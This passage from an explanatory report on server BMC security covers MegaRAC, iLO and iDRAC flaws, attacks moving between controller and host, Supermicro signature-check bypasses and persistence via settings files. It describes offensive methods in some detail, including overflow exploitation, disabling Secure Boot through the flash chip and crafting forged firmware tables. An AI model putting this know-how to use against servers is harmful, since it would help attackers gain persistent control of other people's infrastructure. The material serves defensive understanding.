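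The last step is for the operator to install the update, and no public record shows how long operators typically took. Updating a BMC requires downtime. Babkin said that he had never seen a BMC that updates itself, and that many administrators are afraid to update theirs because a failed update can cause problems. New servers may need updating too, because makers often ship them with firmware that is months old. Eclypsium's staff thought it unlikely that every federal agency would install the patch by 16 July.

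Some servers will never receive a fix, because their makers no longer support them. Owners can isolate the controller or, in the worst case, replace the server.

### Who exploited it?

In March 2025 Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used the flaw, and The Hacker News reported the same. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog 14 weeks later. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC vulnerability in the catalog, although attackers had already been using the 2017 iLO 4 flaw for years.

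Nobody has publicly said who the attackers were, whom they attacked or what they did once inside. A week after the listing, the podcast's host, Paul Asadoorian, said Eclypsium had no evidence pointing to any group or country. As speculation, he shared a language model's list of likely culprits, which included several groups linked to China but is not evidence. His colleague Wes Dobry expected ransomware gangs to be interested as well, because an intruder who can reach one BMC from an administrator's computer can probably reach all of them.

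Very little more emerged about the exploitation over the following year. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-54085* (2026), a record from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists exploitation of the flaw as confirmed and its use in malware as unknown. When Moore reviewed the history of BMC attacks in August 2026, he cited the KEV entry without naming an attacker.

The listing is still good evidence that somebody used the flaw. CISA checks the reports it receives before it adds an entry, according to Asadoorian, citing a former manager of the catalog. But an entry doesn't show the scale of the attacks, so this one could represent a single break-in or a long campaign.

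How the attackers learned the method is also unknown. Eclypsium's March 2025 report included a working example, unlike its 2023 report. The attackers may have copied it or worked out the flaw by comparing AMI's old and new firmware. Babkin defended leaving an example out in 2023, saying it had taken attackers two years to do what might otherwise have taken 15 minutes. By the same reasoning, publishing one in 2025, before some makers had released a fix, may have led to attacks sooner.

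Babkin gave two possible reasons why no BMC flaw had reached the catalog until 2025. One was that organisations with many servers usually keep their BMCs on a separate network, where attackers have trouble reaching them. The other was that attacks had been happening for years before anyone noticed. The second is hard to rule out, because few defenders can see what happens on a controller.

### NVIDIA's study

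Eclypsium had concentrated on Redfish. NVIDIA's security researchers looked mainly at the older protocol, IPMI, and found MegaRAC no more secure there. While examining one of NVIDIA's own products, they found 18 flaws in AMI's code and built working exploits for nine of them. NVIDIA's written account dates from June 2025, but DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023) lists a talk on the work from 12 August 2023, about three weeks after Eclypsium disclosed its second set of flaws.

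Two of the weaknesses NVIDIA describes help an attacker who has no password. One is the password leak built into IPMI, which works only for someone who knows a valid username. The other made MegaRAC's usernames easy to discover. When someone tried to log in, the controller compared the name with the real one letter by letter and stopped at the first difference. A slightly longer delay meant more opening letters were correct, so an attacker could work out the name by measuring response times. The attacker still had to guess the password, and a long random one would probably have stopped the attack.

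Attackers could exploit another flaw without a username or password. During a login attempt, the controller copied text from the sender into a fixed amount of memory without checking whether it would fit. Text that was too long overwrote neighbouring memory, including a value that determined which instructions the program ran next. The team used this to run their own code on the controller before the login had finished.

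Programmers have made this kind of mistake for decades, and modern systems have several protections that limit the damage. NVIDIA found that MegaRAC lacked all of these:

- **Data execution prevention** stops the processor from running the contents of memory meant for data, such as text that an attacker has sent.
- **Stack cookies** are check values placed in memory, which an overflow is likely to alter, so that the program can notice and stop.
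- **Address space layout randomisation** puts programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not know where to aim.
- **Control flow integrity** restricts a program to jumps that its developers intended.
- **Sandboxing** limits what an attacker can do after taking over one program.

The team reported that the exploit was not difficult to write without these defences. The lack of defences also makes any similar mistake elsewhere in MegaRAC easier to exploit.

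Other flaws required a login. One function let a user query the controller's database of accounts. The passwords were encrypted, but the controller stored the keys alongside them, so the team could recover every password. Another function let a user read and change the memory of the program that handles IPMI. The team used it to switch on a hidden download feature and, with another flaw, copied protected system files. These functions were on by default. From the controller, the researchers also got into the host's operating system.

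### When a login is no protection

MegaRAC flaws that require a login are still urgent, even though they tend to get lower severity scores, because an attacker can use another flaw to get in first. Babkin pointed out that the flaws Eclypsium and NVIDIA found can be combined on the same controller. An attacker can use CVE-2024-54085 to create an administrator account and then use one of the flaws NVIDIA found to run code. The reverse order also works, with the attacker getting in through IPMI and then using Redfish for the second step.

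A controller with only some of the patches may therefore still be open to a complete takeover. Babkin thought this was likely on some servers. He said the public description of at least one of NVIDIA's flaws mentioned only reading a password, although a determined attacker could use the flaw to run commands. Makers who judged such flaws by their descriptions may have decided not to fix them.

Patches fix only the flaws that researchers have found and reported. In the same podcast, Babkin asked what an operator would do if another flaw affected half its servers a year later. Thirteen months later, in August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* listed MegaRAC among eight BMC implementations affected by newly discovered flaws.

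## How does an attacker get from the controller to the server, and back?

An intruder who has taken over a BMC usually wants the host, because the host holds the data and runs the workloads. They can reach it by using the controller's ordinary management functions, writing to the chip that holds the host's start-up firmware, or reading and changing the host's memory while it runs. Intruders can also move from the host to the controller.

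### Restarting the server from the controller

The simplest attack is to restart the server and interfere with its start-up. According to Perigaud and colleagues, security testers had reported for years that anyone who logged in to an iLO with a default password could start the server from their own disk image and copy its unencrypted data.

*The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* (Soler and Waisman, 2018) describes two versions of this attack for Dell's iDRAC. In the first, the attacker restarts a Linux server and uses the remote console to boot it into a maintenance mode that requires no password. In the second, the attacker boots the server from a remote disk image that adds a backdoor to the installed Windows or Linux system. Soler and Waisman call both methods "very noisy", since a restart interrupts whatever the server was doing and somebody may ask why. The controller also appears to the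 host as a USB keyboard and disk, and on Dell servers as a network card. They suggest that an attacker might exploit flaws in the host's drivers through these devices without a restart, but they did not test this.

An attacker who controls a Dell server's iDRAC can also change what the host runs at start-up. Moore found that the iDRAC presents virtual disks to the host, which runs software from them before its operating system loads. Dell designed it this way for its own maintenance tools.

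Many of the commands that makers have added to IPMI also affect the host. Moore catalogued 1,294 distinct commands of this kind from 19 makers, in 1,498 entries:

- 460 entries involve the screen, power and remote disks;
- 381 read information about the host, such as crash reports;
- 405 involve the host's firmware settings, including its start-up order and firmware passwords;
- 252 reach the processor, memory or firmware chip directly.

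### NVIDIA's test

After taking over a BMC running MegaRAC, NVIDIA's researchers moved from the controller to the host. They used the remote console to change the settings of the boot loader, the small program that loads the operating system. This gave them a command prompt on the host without a username or password.

In that test, Secure Boot was not enabled and the disk was not encrypted, so the team could read the files on it. These included old firmware update images, which the team used to study the BMC's original firmware in more detail.

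Secure Boot might not have stopped them. NVIDIA points out that an attacker could open the host's firmware settings through the BMC and turn Secure Boot off, unless a password protected those settings. NVIDIA does not say whether this server had one.

The team also found a way to change the setting without using the menu. A programming interface on the BMC could read and write the host's firmware chip, which holds the stored settings and the start-up code. The team altered the stored settings to disable Secure Boot, which NVIDIA says they tested and confirmed. A firmware password would probably not have prevented this, because it protects the menu and the team wrote directly to the chip.

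This is good evidence that a BMC can defeat Secure Boot on at least one server design. NVIDIA doesn't report a complete attack on a server with disk encryption, Secure Boot and a firmware password all switched on, which would have been a harder test.

### Reading and changing the host's memory

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write the host's memory without involving the host's processor. Network cards use it to move data quickly. A BMC with DMA can attack a running server without a restart or a login, and Moore notes that the host's operating system cannot detect this.

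Perigaud and colleagues demonstrated this on HPE's iLO 4. One of the controller's programs could read and write a range of the host's memory, apparently to collect records of hardware errors. On a server running an up-to-date version of Ubuntu Linux, the researchers copied the kernel, the core of the operating system, out of memory. They replaced unused parts of the kernel with their own code and made the system run it. In another demonstration, they connected an existing memory-attack tool through iLO. The tool took 2 minutes and 38 seconds to find the kernel and load code into it.

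They also worked with Adrien Guinet of the security firm Quarkslab to use this access to repair a server hit by the 2017 NotPetya malware. NotPetya encrypted a computer's disk and then restarted the computer, but the key stayed in memory. The researchers read the key through iLO and started the malware's decryption code. An attacker could presumably use the same access to steal the key to an ordinary encrypted disk, since a running server must keep that key in memory.

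The iLO 4 result may not apply to other makers' controllers. In *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, Iooss (2019) examined the connections of an iDRAC 8 in a Dell PowerEdge R730 for France's national cybersecurity agency. None of them seemed to give access to the host's memory, though one lead remained open. Moore's slides list this work as a case of a Dell controller reading host memory, but the article does not support that description. Iooss may have reported further progress in the conference talk.

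Moore's team found the attack harder on boards with ASPEED chips, and in August 2026 still described it as work in progress. On the older AST2400 and AST2500, a BMC can reach only the first 4 gigabytes of the host's memory, a small part of what a modern server has. The BMC must also get permission to start memory transfers, which is harder on the newer AST2600. The AST2600 has another connection that can write to a much larger range of the host's memory addresses but cannot read from them, so an attacker would have to write without seeing what the memory holds.

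The host can also restrict DMA with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Moore found that an IOMMU can block the ASPEED attack. But a controller that can alter the host's firmware settings may be able to start the host with the IOMMU off, and on servers that run virtual machines, some IOMMU configurations expose the virtual machines' memory to the BMC.

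Some other management and support processors also have this kind of access. According to CanSecWest's *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium presented a DMA attack launched against the host from BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network card with its own processors.

Each of the usual protections covers only some of these attacks:

| Protection | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
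|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Reading or altering files after starting from another disk | Erasing the disk, or taking the key from a running host's memory |
| Firmware password | Changing start-up settings through the remote console | Writing to the firmware chip directly, on servers where the BMC can do so |
| Secure Boot | Starting software that the owner has not approved | Switching Secure Boot off first, or changing memory after start-up |
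| IOMMU | Reaching the host's memory from the BMC | Attacks that restart the host, including ones that turn the IOMMU off |

### From the host to the controller

An intruder who starts on the host often has an easier task. The host and the BMC don't check each other's identity, and Moore lists five kinds of connection between them. Three let the host control the BMC, and two let the BMC reach the host.

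Soler and Waisman tried this on a Dell server. Dell's management tool requires a BMC login when used over the network, but not when run on the host. From the host, they could view the controller's accounts, including the scrambled passwords, and install newer or older firmware. Even a fully patched controller was vulnerable, because they could install an old version with a serious flaw that Dell had fixed in March 2018 and use that flaw to take over the controller. They could then restore the current version and keep their access.

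Perigaud and colleagues found more than 100 commands on iLO 4's internal channel, which also needs no password. A host administrator could use them to create a BMC administrator account or read the controller's factory-set password. The channel still worked when the owner had disabled iLO.

The researchers also found CVE-2018-7078, a flaw in the firmware update code that let them install altered firmware from the host. HPE fixed it in iLO 4 version 2.60 in May 2018 and in iLO 5 version 1.30 that June. The fix did not add a login to the internal channel, which Moore says HPE ships as a feature.

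All of this requires full administrator rights on the host. An intruder with those rights already controls the host's data, but the BMC also gives them a place to hide and possibly a way into the management network.

### Pantsdown

The Dell and HPE attacks used management software that the companies had written. CVE-2019-6260, nicknamed "Pantsdown", came from the controller chip. *CVE-2019-6260* (Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues, 2019) reported that ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 have built-in connections through which the host can read and write all of the BMC's memory, including its firmware chip. ASPEED included them so that developers could recover a BMC with broken firmware and the host could run the BMC's hardware if it had no firmware.

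The most dangerous of these connections were on whenever the chip first received power, and many server makers had never switched them off. The flaw affected OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's, on servers with either Intel-type or IBM processors. An administrator of the host could:

- copy the BMC's firmware, alter it and write it back;
- replace the BMC's administrator password in memory;
- stop the BMC's processor until someone cut the mains power.

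The attacker needs no BMC account and sends nothing over the management network. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity score as 9.8 in *CVE-2019-6260* (2019). That looks high for an attack that normally requires administrator rights on the host. Jeffery and colleagues acknowledged a debate over whether the flaw is local or remote, which depends on whether the link between host and BMC counts as a network.

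No update could remove the connections from the chips, so firmware had to switch them off. The obvious setting for the most exposed connection blocked writing but still allowed reading, and fully closing it disabled some functions that certain servers needed. Some servers needed changes to both the BMC's firmware and the host's. OpenBMC left it to each server's maintainers to turn on the fix, because only they knew which connections their hardware used.

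Vulnerable servers therefore stayed in use. Chamorro and Weekly write in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that Cloudflare, which runs a large internet delivery network, later learned that some firmware versions on its Quanta servers had the flaw. Quanta supplied a patch, and Cloudflare's logs showed no malicious activity. Moore says affected parts shipped for years after 2019, and his DEF CON slides list the newer AST2600 among the chips that ship with such connections enabled.

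### The Cloudborne test

Getting administrator rights on the host is an obstacle for an outsider attacking a company's own server, but a customer who rents a bare-metal cloud server receives a whole physical machine and administrator rights to it as part of the service. When the customer leaves, the provider rents the same machine to somebody else.

Eclypsium tested whether a change to the BMC would survive that handover, and published the results in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne. It rented a Supermicro server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service, choosing a data centre with few machines of that type so it had a good chance of getting the same one back. Eclypsium already knew that this hardware would accept altered BMC firmware.

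The researchers recorded the server's serial numbers and confirmed that it had the latest BMC firmware. They then changed a single bit in a comment in one of the firmware's text files, which had no effect on how the controller worked, and installed the altered version. They also created an extra BMC administrator account. After returning the server to IBM, they rented machines from a different customer account until they received the same server.

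IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. The BMC's main administrator password was also unchanged. Its logs had survived too, so a new customer could learn something about the previous one from them.

The test showed that IBM wasn't reinstalling the BMC's firmware between customers, at least on this machine. It did not involve a working implant, and Eclypsium did not report finding one left by anyone else. An attacker could not easily choose who rented the server next, so the method is better suited to attacking whoever that happens to be than to attacking a particular victim.

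Eclypsium first reported the flaw to IBM on 6 September 2018 and had seen no sign of a fix by 16 February 2019. IBM published its response on 25 February, the day before Eclypsium's article. It issued a firmware update and classed the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component*. Eclypsium scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and argued that a BMC's modest processor does not limit the harm, because the controller can still reach the host's files, memory and firmware.

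Eclypsium has the better case. Customers pay for a dedicated machine partly to keep other people's code away from their data, and an implant in the BMC would defeat that purpose. The risk is smaller on ordinary cloud servers, where an attacker would first have to break out of a virtual machine to reach the BMC. Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable the internal channel that gives the host access to the BMC.

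### From one server to the next

An attacker can combine the two directions to move between servers. They take over one host, move to its BMC and use that BMC's network connection to attack other BMCs. They can then enter the host that each of those BMCs manages.

Soler and Waisman carried out the middle part of this. From a Dell host they took over its iDRAC, then sent their traffic through it to attack an HP iLO on the same management network. Keeping the BMCs on a separate network did not prevent the attack, because it came through a server already connected to that network.

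Companies often divide their servers into security zones but connect all the BMCs to a single management network. A public web server and a protected database server may have no connection through their hosts, but their BMCs can still reach each other. Soler and Waisman warned that a break-in at the web server could spread to the database server this way. Moore's team planned to demonstrate a similar attack live in August 2026, according to runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*.

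### How far Moore's team got in 2026

Moore divided a complete attack into five steps, starting with an outsider who has no login and ending with control of the host. A table in the August 2026 Black Hat talk rates each step as demonstrated, partial, provided by the platform's own features, or not established. The table covers iLO 4, three generations of Supermicro servers (X11, H13 and X14), NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the Chinese maker H3C's HDM3 and Dell's iDRAC 10.

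| Step | General method |
|---|---|
| From no login to a session on the controller | Errors in the login process or in how the controller handles memory |
| From a limited account to administrator | Errors that let a user raise their own rights |
| From administrator to full control of the controller's software | Misuse of maintenance functions, sometimes after installing older firmware |
| From full control to altered firmware | Weaknesses in the checks on firmware |
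| From altered firmware to the host | Control of the host's start-up, or access to its memory |

Overall, Moore found that attackers can combine flaws to become administrator or gain full control of the controller, but that altering the firmware is difficult and reaching the host is harder still. The team found four ways in three vendors' software to become administrator without a login. For most of its 123 confirmed findings, an attacker needs a valid login.

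The last step varies most between products. Moore called it trivial on HPE's iLO, because of the memory access that Perigaud and colleagues had found. On Supermicro's ASPEED-based boards, the memory attack was "very close" but unfinished. An attacker there could still use the remote disk or console to control how the host starts, though Secure Boot and disk encryption limit this.

The team used nine physical servers from two makers, but the table covers products from five. The ratings for at least three makers must therefore depend on emulated firmware or code analysis, which can miss protections in the real hardware. Outsiders cannot yet check many of the findings, because runZero is withholding technical details until the makers have had time to respond.

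## Can signature checks keep malicious firmware out of Supermicro and HPE controllers?

Supermicro and HPE controllers are designed to reject firmware that their maker has not signed. The checks stop simple attempts to install altered firmware, which is probably part of why Moore found that step so difficult. Between 2018 and 2026, however, researchers ran altered firmware on both makers' controllers without breaking the cryptography. They exploited errors in the software that controls what is checked and when.

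### How a signed update should work

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The maker signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and every controller holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. Before releasing an update, the maker computes a digest of the firmware image, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the image. It then signs the digest. When an administrator uploads the image, the controller should:

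1. compute the digest again from the image it has received;
2. use the public key to check that the maker's signature matches this digest;
3. write the image to its flash chip only if the two match.

Supermicro's controllers generally check firmware using a SHA-512 digest and an RSA-4096 signature, according to *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), an analysis for the firmware security company Binarly. They take the public key from the firmware already running, so an attacker cannot simply put a different key in the uploaded image.

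The controller needs to check its firmware every time it starts, as well as during updates, because an intruder may be able to write to the flash chip directly, as researchers did on iLO 4. This startup check is known as secure boot. The root of trust checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on until all the firmware has loaded.

Preventing downgrades requires a separate safeguard, because an old version with a known flaw still has the maker's signature and passes both checks. A controller can record the oldest version it may accept, preferably in hardware that an intruder cannot rewrite.

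### The error in Supermicro's check

A Supermicro firmware image has several parts, including the bootloader, the kernel and the file system. It also contains a table that lists the location and length of each signed part. The controller read this table, joined the listed parts and computed their digest.

This meant the image influenced which of its own parts the controller checked. An attacker without the private key could keep the genuine parts in unused space elsewhere in the image and change the table to point to them. The digest would still match Supermicro's signature, but the controller would run the attacker's code.

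Alexander Tereshkin, who had also worked on NVIDIA's MegaRAC study, found the flaw. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits him, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-10237 and rates its severity high. Supermicro released a patch in January 2025, and also fixed two memory errors that Tereshkin had found in the code that reads an uploaded image. Ivanov explains that an attacker could upload a malformed image and use those errors to run code on the controller during the checking process.

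### Three rounds of patches

Binarly found a way around the January patch in May 2025, according to *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a conference talk that shares its title with Ivanov's article. Binarly also found the same kind of error in a second version of the check, which Supermicro uses on other boards. Supermicro patched both flaws in September, and Binarly bypassed both patches in October.

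| Flaw | Made public | What it bypassed | What Binarly ran on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The original check, tested on an X12STW-F board | An altered file system |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The patch for CVE-2024-10237 | An altered bootloader |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | The second version of the check, tested on an X13SEM-F board | An altered kernel |
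| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The patch for CVE-2025-7937 | An altered bootloader |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The patch for CVE-2025-6198 | An altered kernel |

The first patch restricted where the table could place parts of the firmware and which parts it could mark as signed. But the controller still searched the image for a table and used the first one it found. Binarly's researchers supplied a table that followed the new rules but still directed the check away from the code they had changed.

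In September Supermicro added rules about the table's position. On the X12STW-F it also removed the January restrictions, so an attacker could again list parts at locations they chose. On the X13SEM-F, the list of signed parts now had to include the table's own location. An entry covering a single byte of the table satisfied that rule, so the rest of the table could still be false.

In both rounds, Supermicro added rules to catch the false tables it had seen but did not ensure that the signature covered the table the controller was using. The January 2026 patches fixed this. On the X12STW-F, the controller now confirms that the table it reads is the one included in the digest, and it accepts the other parts only in fixed positions. On the X13SEM-F, the permitted layout ensures that any change to the bootloader, kernel, file system or table changes the digest.

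Ivanov (2026) reviewed the new code in *Have you patched?* and concluded that Supermicro had fixed the flaws, which took the company more than a year. In the meantime, a server running the version recommended in September 2025 was patched against one flaw but still vulnerable to the next. The X12STW-F needs version 01.08.08 or later. For the X13SEM-F, Ivanov found the fix in version 01.06.10.

### What the final patch left open

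One of Ivanov's two reservations about the final patch was that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so every older, vulnerable image still has a valid signature. The new rules block older firmware for these two boards only because it keeps some parts in positions that are no longer allowed. Matrosov and Pagani warn that downgrades could become possible again. New keys would be more dependable, provided that the controllers stopped accepting the old ones.

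The second problem is that Supermicro put the new check in the BMC's ordinary Linux system, where an intruder who already had full control might be able to skip it. The X13SEM-F had originally checked signatures in a separate, protected environment, and Ivanov could not tell why Supermicro put the new check elsewhere.

Researchers have continued to find flaws that let attackers run code on Supermicro's controllers. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU servers for AI, found one in the email settings. Exploiting it requires administrator rights, and Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for it lists "permanent compromise of the controller" among the possible results. The notice also labels its table of affected boards with the number of one of the signature flaws, CVE-2025-12006. This apparent mistake could lead an owner to the wrong firmware version.

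In July 2026 Supermicro disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-3821, in a command-line management service. It lets a user with a valid login run code on the BMC and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026), by the German server maker Thomas-Krenn. Supermicro has issued firmware updates for both flaws. Although neither is an error in signature checking, a flaw of this kind may give an intruder enough control to skip the new check on boards that run it in the ordinary system.

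### How CVE-2025-6198 got past the root of trust

Supermicro advertises a hardware root of trust in its documentation for the X13SEM-F, which should have stopped an altered kernel from running even after it passed the update check. Binarly installed an altered image on a real board, watched the controller's messages through debugging pins on the motherboard, and saw the altered kernel start normally.

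Binarly had bypassed the root of trust without breaking it. At start-up, the controller checked only the bootloader, and nothing checked the kernel that the bootloader then loaded. Binarly changed the kernel but not the bootloader, so the check still passed. Ivanov reported the same result for CVE-2025-12007 in January 2026, with the root-of-trust feature on or off.

The update check was therefore the only protection for most of the firmware on this board. Anyone who got past it once could keep their code on the controller through every restart. Ivanov's review of the January 2026 patches describes changes to the update check but none to the start-up check, so the kernel may still be unprotected at start-up.

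Binarly had earlier reported that Supermicro's root of trust used public keys intended for testing to check some parts of the firmware at start-up. Supermicro replied that other code also checked the image with its real keys. Ivanov pointed out that CVE-2025-6198 was a failure in that other code.

Downgrades were possible too. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists "anti-rollback" among the security features of its recent servers, though it notes that some features may not apply to every product. Yet Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that an X13SEM-F with the September 2025 patch accepted version 01.03.47, which lacked the patch. An attacker who could not get past the new check could therefore have installed the older firmware to bring back the old check.

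### How serious were these flaws?

Binarly warned that an attacker could take complete control of the BMC, keep it through restarts, reach the host's operating system and spread to other machines. It suggested that the attacker might trick an administrator into installing an altered image. The attacker could also install it directly after stealing a password or exploiting another flaw.

Supermicro and other organisations described the risk in more moderate terms. The Spanish version of Supermicro's September 2025 notice, *Divulgación de vulnerabilidades*, scored both flaws 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. That score takes into account that an attacker needs administrator rights on the controller. The Hacker News' *Two New Supermicro BMC Bugs Allow Malicious Firmware* (2025) called both flaws medium severity and gave CVE-2025-7937 a score of 6.6.

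Supermicro knew of no malicious use. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), CISA also recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-7937, judged that an attack would be hard to automate and rated the possible technical impact as total. But CISA made that assessment on 20 September 2025, only four days after the flaw became public, and few owners could have detected an attack on a controller. Binarly later published its demonstration images, which gave attackers working examples to study.

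The need for administrator rights is less reassuring here than for most flaws. Only administrators can install firmware on a controller, and signature checks exist to limit what they, or someone who has stolen their access, can install. An intruder who has stolen a BMC password can use a signature flaw to install code that stays after the owner changes the passwords and deletes unknown accounts, steps that would otherwise remove the intruder.

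Administrator access is also easier to get than the scores suggest. The earlier attacks on Dell and HPE servers showed that an intruder who controls the host can often control the BMC without a password. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reported in August 2026 that Moore's findings, most of them still unpatched, included a login bypass on Supermicro controllers. A score of 7.2 is reasonable for one of the signature flaws alone, but too low for an attack that combines it with a login bypass.

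Supermicro's September notice lists nearly 100 motherboards and chassis modules as affected by CVE-2025-6198 and more than 30 by CVE-2025-7937, with some boards on both lists. One listed board, the H13DSG-OM, carries AMD's MI300X AI accelerators. Binarly demonstrated its attacks on only two boards, but Supermicro had to correct the same code in all the listed products.

### HPE's iLO 5

HPE introduced what it calls a silicon root of trust with iLO 5. Gazet and colleagues describe five stages in iLO 5's start-up: a program fixed permanently in the chip, two bootloaders, the kernel, and an image containing all the controller's applications. The signature checks extend through all five stages, whereas those on Supermicro's X13SEM-F ended after the bootloader.

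In 2018 the researchers found a flaw in one of these checks. CVE-2018-7113, a kernel error, let them start an altered application image. They got the image onto the flash chip by using CVE-2018-7078, the flaw in the update code that they had also found in iLO 4. The hardware checked the first bootloader correctly, but the protection failed at a later stage, as it did on the Supermicro board.

HPE could fix the kernel in new firmware, but it could not make existing controllers reject the old kernel. The hardware had no way to revoke a signature, so the vulnerable kernel would always pass the signature check at boot. The researchers described iLO 5's secure boot as "broken forever" and predicted that attackers could build a "Frankenstein" firmware from an old kernel and newer applications.

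Researchers tested this in a 2021 study. They took HPE's firmware version 2.33, swapped in an older bootloader and the vulnerable kernel, and wrote the result directly to the flash chip on a server they had opened. The controller started and ran until it needed to load the main applications, which the old kernel could not do. The researchers then changed the program that loads those applications, and the controller ran the modified version.

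This let them study how the firmware worked, which was their purpose. It also confirmed that the hardware would still accept the old kernel three years after they had found its flaw. They did not build a complete, working backdoor for version 2.33. Their method requires physical access to the server, so it is most useful for tampering with a server before delivery or while it is out of its owner's possession.

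A remote attacker would need the controller to accept a downgrade. One of the two servers in the study, an ML110 Gen10, accepted version 1.20 through the normal web page. That version contains both of the 2018 flaws. The other server, a newer MicroServer Gen10 Plus, rejected everything before version 1.40. An attacker with an administrator's password could probably have installed a permanent implant on the ML110 without opening the server. The researchers reported the difference to HPE and sent logs to help find the cause.

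### What encryption added

From early 2020, HPE also encrypted its iLO 5 firmware. Encryption hides the code from people who do not have the key, but a signature is still needed to show whether anyone has changed it. Without a sound signature check, someone who obtains the key can still alter the firmware.

Gazet and his colleagues decrypted HPE's firmware, which had two layers of encryption. They removed the first in about a week, after reading a hardware key from a controller with an older flaw that Iooss had reported. The second took much longer, partly because of a timing error in HPE's code. The controller copied a result from its encryption hardware slightly too early, while the first four bytes were still wrong. HPE must have encrypted its firmware with the same wrong value, so the researchers had to reproduce the error to remove the second layer.

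They saw little security benefit in the encryption because a determined attacker could repeat their work and secure boot was already supposed to prevent tampering. The encryption may have done more to slow independent researchers, who normally find flaws by reading the firmware.

During the same study, the researchers found new memory errors in iLO 5 that an intruder on the host could use to run code on the controller. They used one to read users' encrypted passwords, which they could decrypt because the controller stored the key in a file next to them. HPE fixed the errors in version 2.41 in March 2021. The firmware had passed every signature check despite these errors, because a signature shows only who released the code.

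### Persistence without new firmware

In 2026 Moore found a way to make lasting changes to some controllers without altering their firmware. Many controllers let an administrator save the settings to a file and restore them later. On the affected controllers, this file has no signature, so an attacker can modify it. After the administrator or the attacker restores the settings from the modified file, the controller runs the attacker's code with full rights every time it starts.

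Moore demonstrated this on about four generations of hardware and found that resetting the controller did not remove the code. The flaw, CVE-2026-65221, is rated medium. In his DEF CON slides, Moore also lists restored settings as one of the main ways to run code on a BMC, sometimes after forcing the controller to install older firmware.

Neither a signature check during an update nor a complete secure boot would necessarily stop an implant of this kind, because the manufacturer's firmware on the chip is unchanged. An owner who compared it with a clean copy would find no difference. The implant might not need to fake firmware updates the way iLOBleed did. If the controller keeps its settings through an update, as most owners would want, the attacker's code could survive a real update.

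Settings are harder to sign than firmware because they differ between servers, so the maker cannot sign them in advance. A controller could sign its own backups with a key unique to that machine, though this would prevent an owner from copying settings between servers. It could also accept only plain values, such as network addresses and account names, and refuse anything it might later run as a program.

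Moore found other failures in how controllers check files, but the slide that lists them doesn't name the makers. One controller checked firmware with only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but doesn't stop an attacker, who can recalculate it. Another took its verification key from a file that a user could replace. This resembles Supermicro's original mistake, because it also let an attacker supply part of the information used to check their own file.

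## What lasting damage can a compromised controller do?

An intruder who controls a BMC can damage a server in ways that reinstalling its operating system does not repair. The owner can fix some damage by restoring a backup, which may take hours or days, but if the processor is destroyed, someone has to physically replace it.

| Damage | What repair takes | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Restoring a backup | Seen in attacks |
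| Forced shutdowns and restarts | Regaining control of the controller | A related laboratory test; the endless loop through MegaRAC is only asserted |
| Corrupted firmware | Rewriting a flash chip by hand | Shown in a laboratory |
| Destroyed parts | Replacing them | Shown in a laboratory, on one model of board |

### Lost data

iLOBleed is the clearest case, since The Record reported that attackers used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations. A backup repairs this kind of damage, provided that the owner removes the implant first and that the attackers did not wipe the backups too.

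A larger case is much less certain. In 2025 hackers claimed to have wiped 7,000 physical and virtual servers at the Russian airline Aeroflot. According to BleepingComputer, they also claimed to have reached about 100 iLO interfaces. They listed 122 hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, as well. Someone who controls a hypervisor can delete its virtual machines without using a BMC, so the iLO access may have played little part in the wiping.

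### Shutdowns and restart loops

Anyone with administrator rights on a BMC can switch off its host, but the owner can normally switch it on again. In its 2023 article on MegaRAC, Eclypsium described how an attacker could prolong the outage by making the controller shut the host down every few seconds and blocking administrators from using the controller to stop it. Eclypsium thought that this would suit extortion and that victims could easily mistake the implant for faulty hardware. The attacker could also send the same command from one compromised BMC to every vulnerable BMC on the management network.

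Eclypsium did not report testing any of this. The shutdown hardly needs testing, because it is an ordinary BMC function. Locking out administrators is also plausible, since an intruder with full control of a BMC can change its accounts and stop its services.

Eclypsium's claim that victims could not stop the loop is doubtful. If the attacker were sending the commands from another machine, unplugging the management network should end it. If the attacker had put the code in the BMC's firmware, cutting the mains power would not help, because the controller would load the same code when the power returned. Someone would have to rewrite the chip, which Eclypsium warned could require special tools and even soldering. In 2025 Eclypsium said more cautiously that operators could not interrupt such restart cycles "without physical intervention", but it offered no new test.

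The closest published experiment is in *PMFault*, by Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham. They used an ASRock E3C246D4I-2T board and assumed that the attacker had administrator rights on the host, as a customer renting a bare-metal server would. They switched off the voltage regulator, which supplies the processor with power at the right voltage, and the server went down at once. Sending the usual remote restart command put it into an endless loop of failed starts, and the BMC could not return the regulator to normal over the network. Somebody had to go to the machine and disconnect and reconnect its power.

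The ASRock test shows that an attacker can leave a server in a state that its administrator cannot fix remotely. However, the test did no permanent damage, and it worked through the regulator rather than the repeated shutdown commands that Eclypsium described.

### Corrupted firmware

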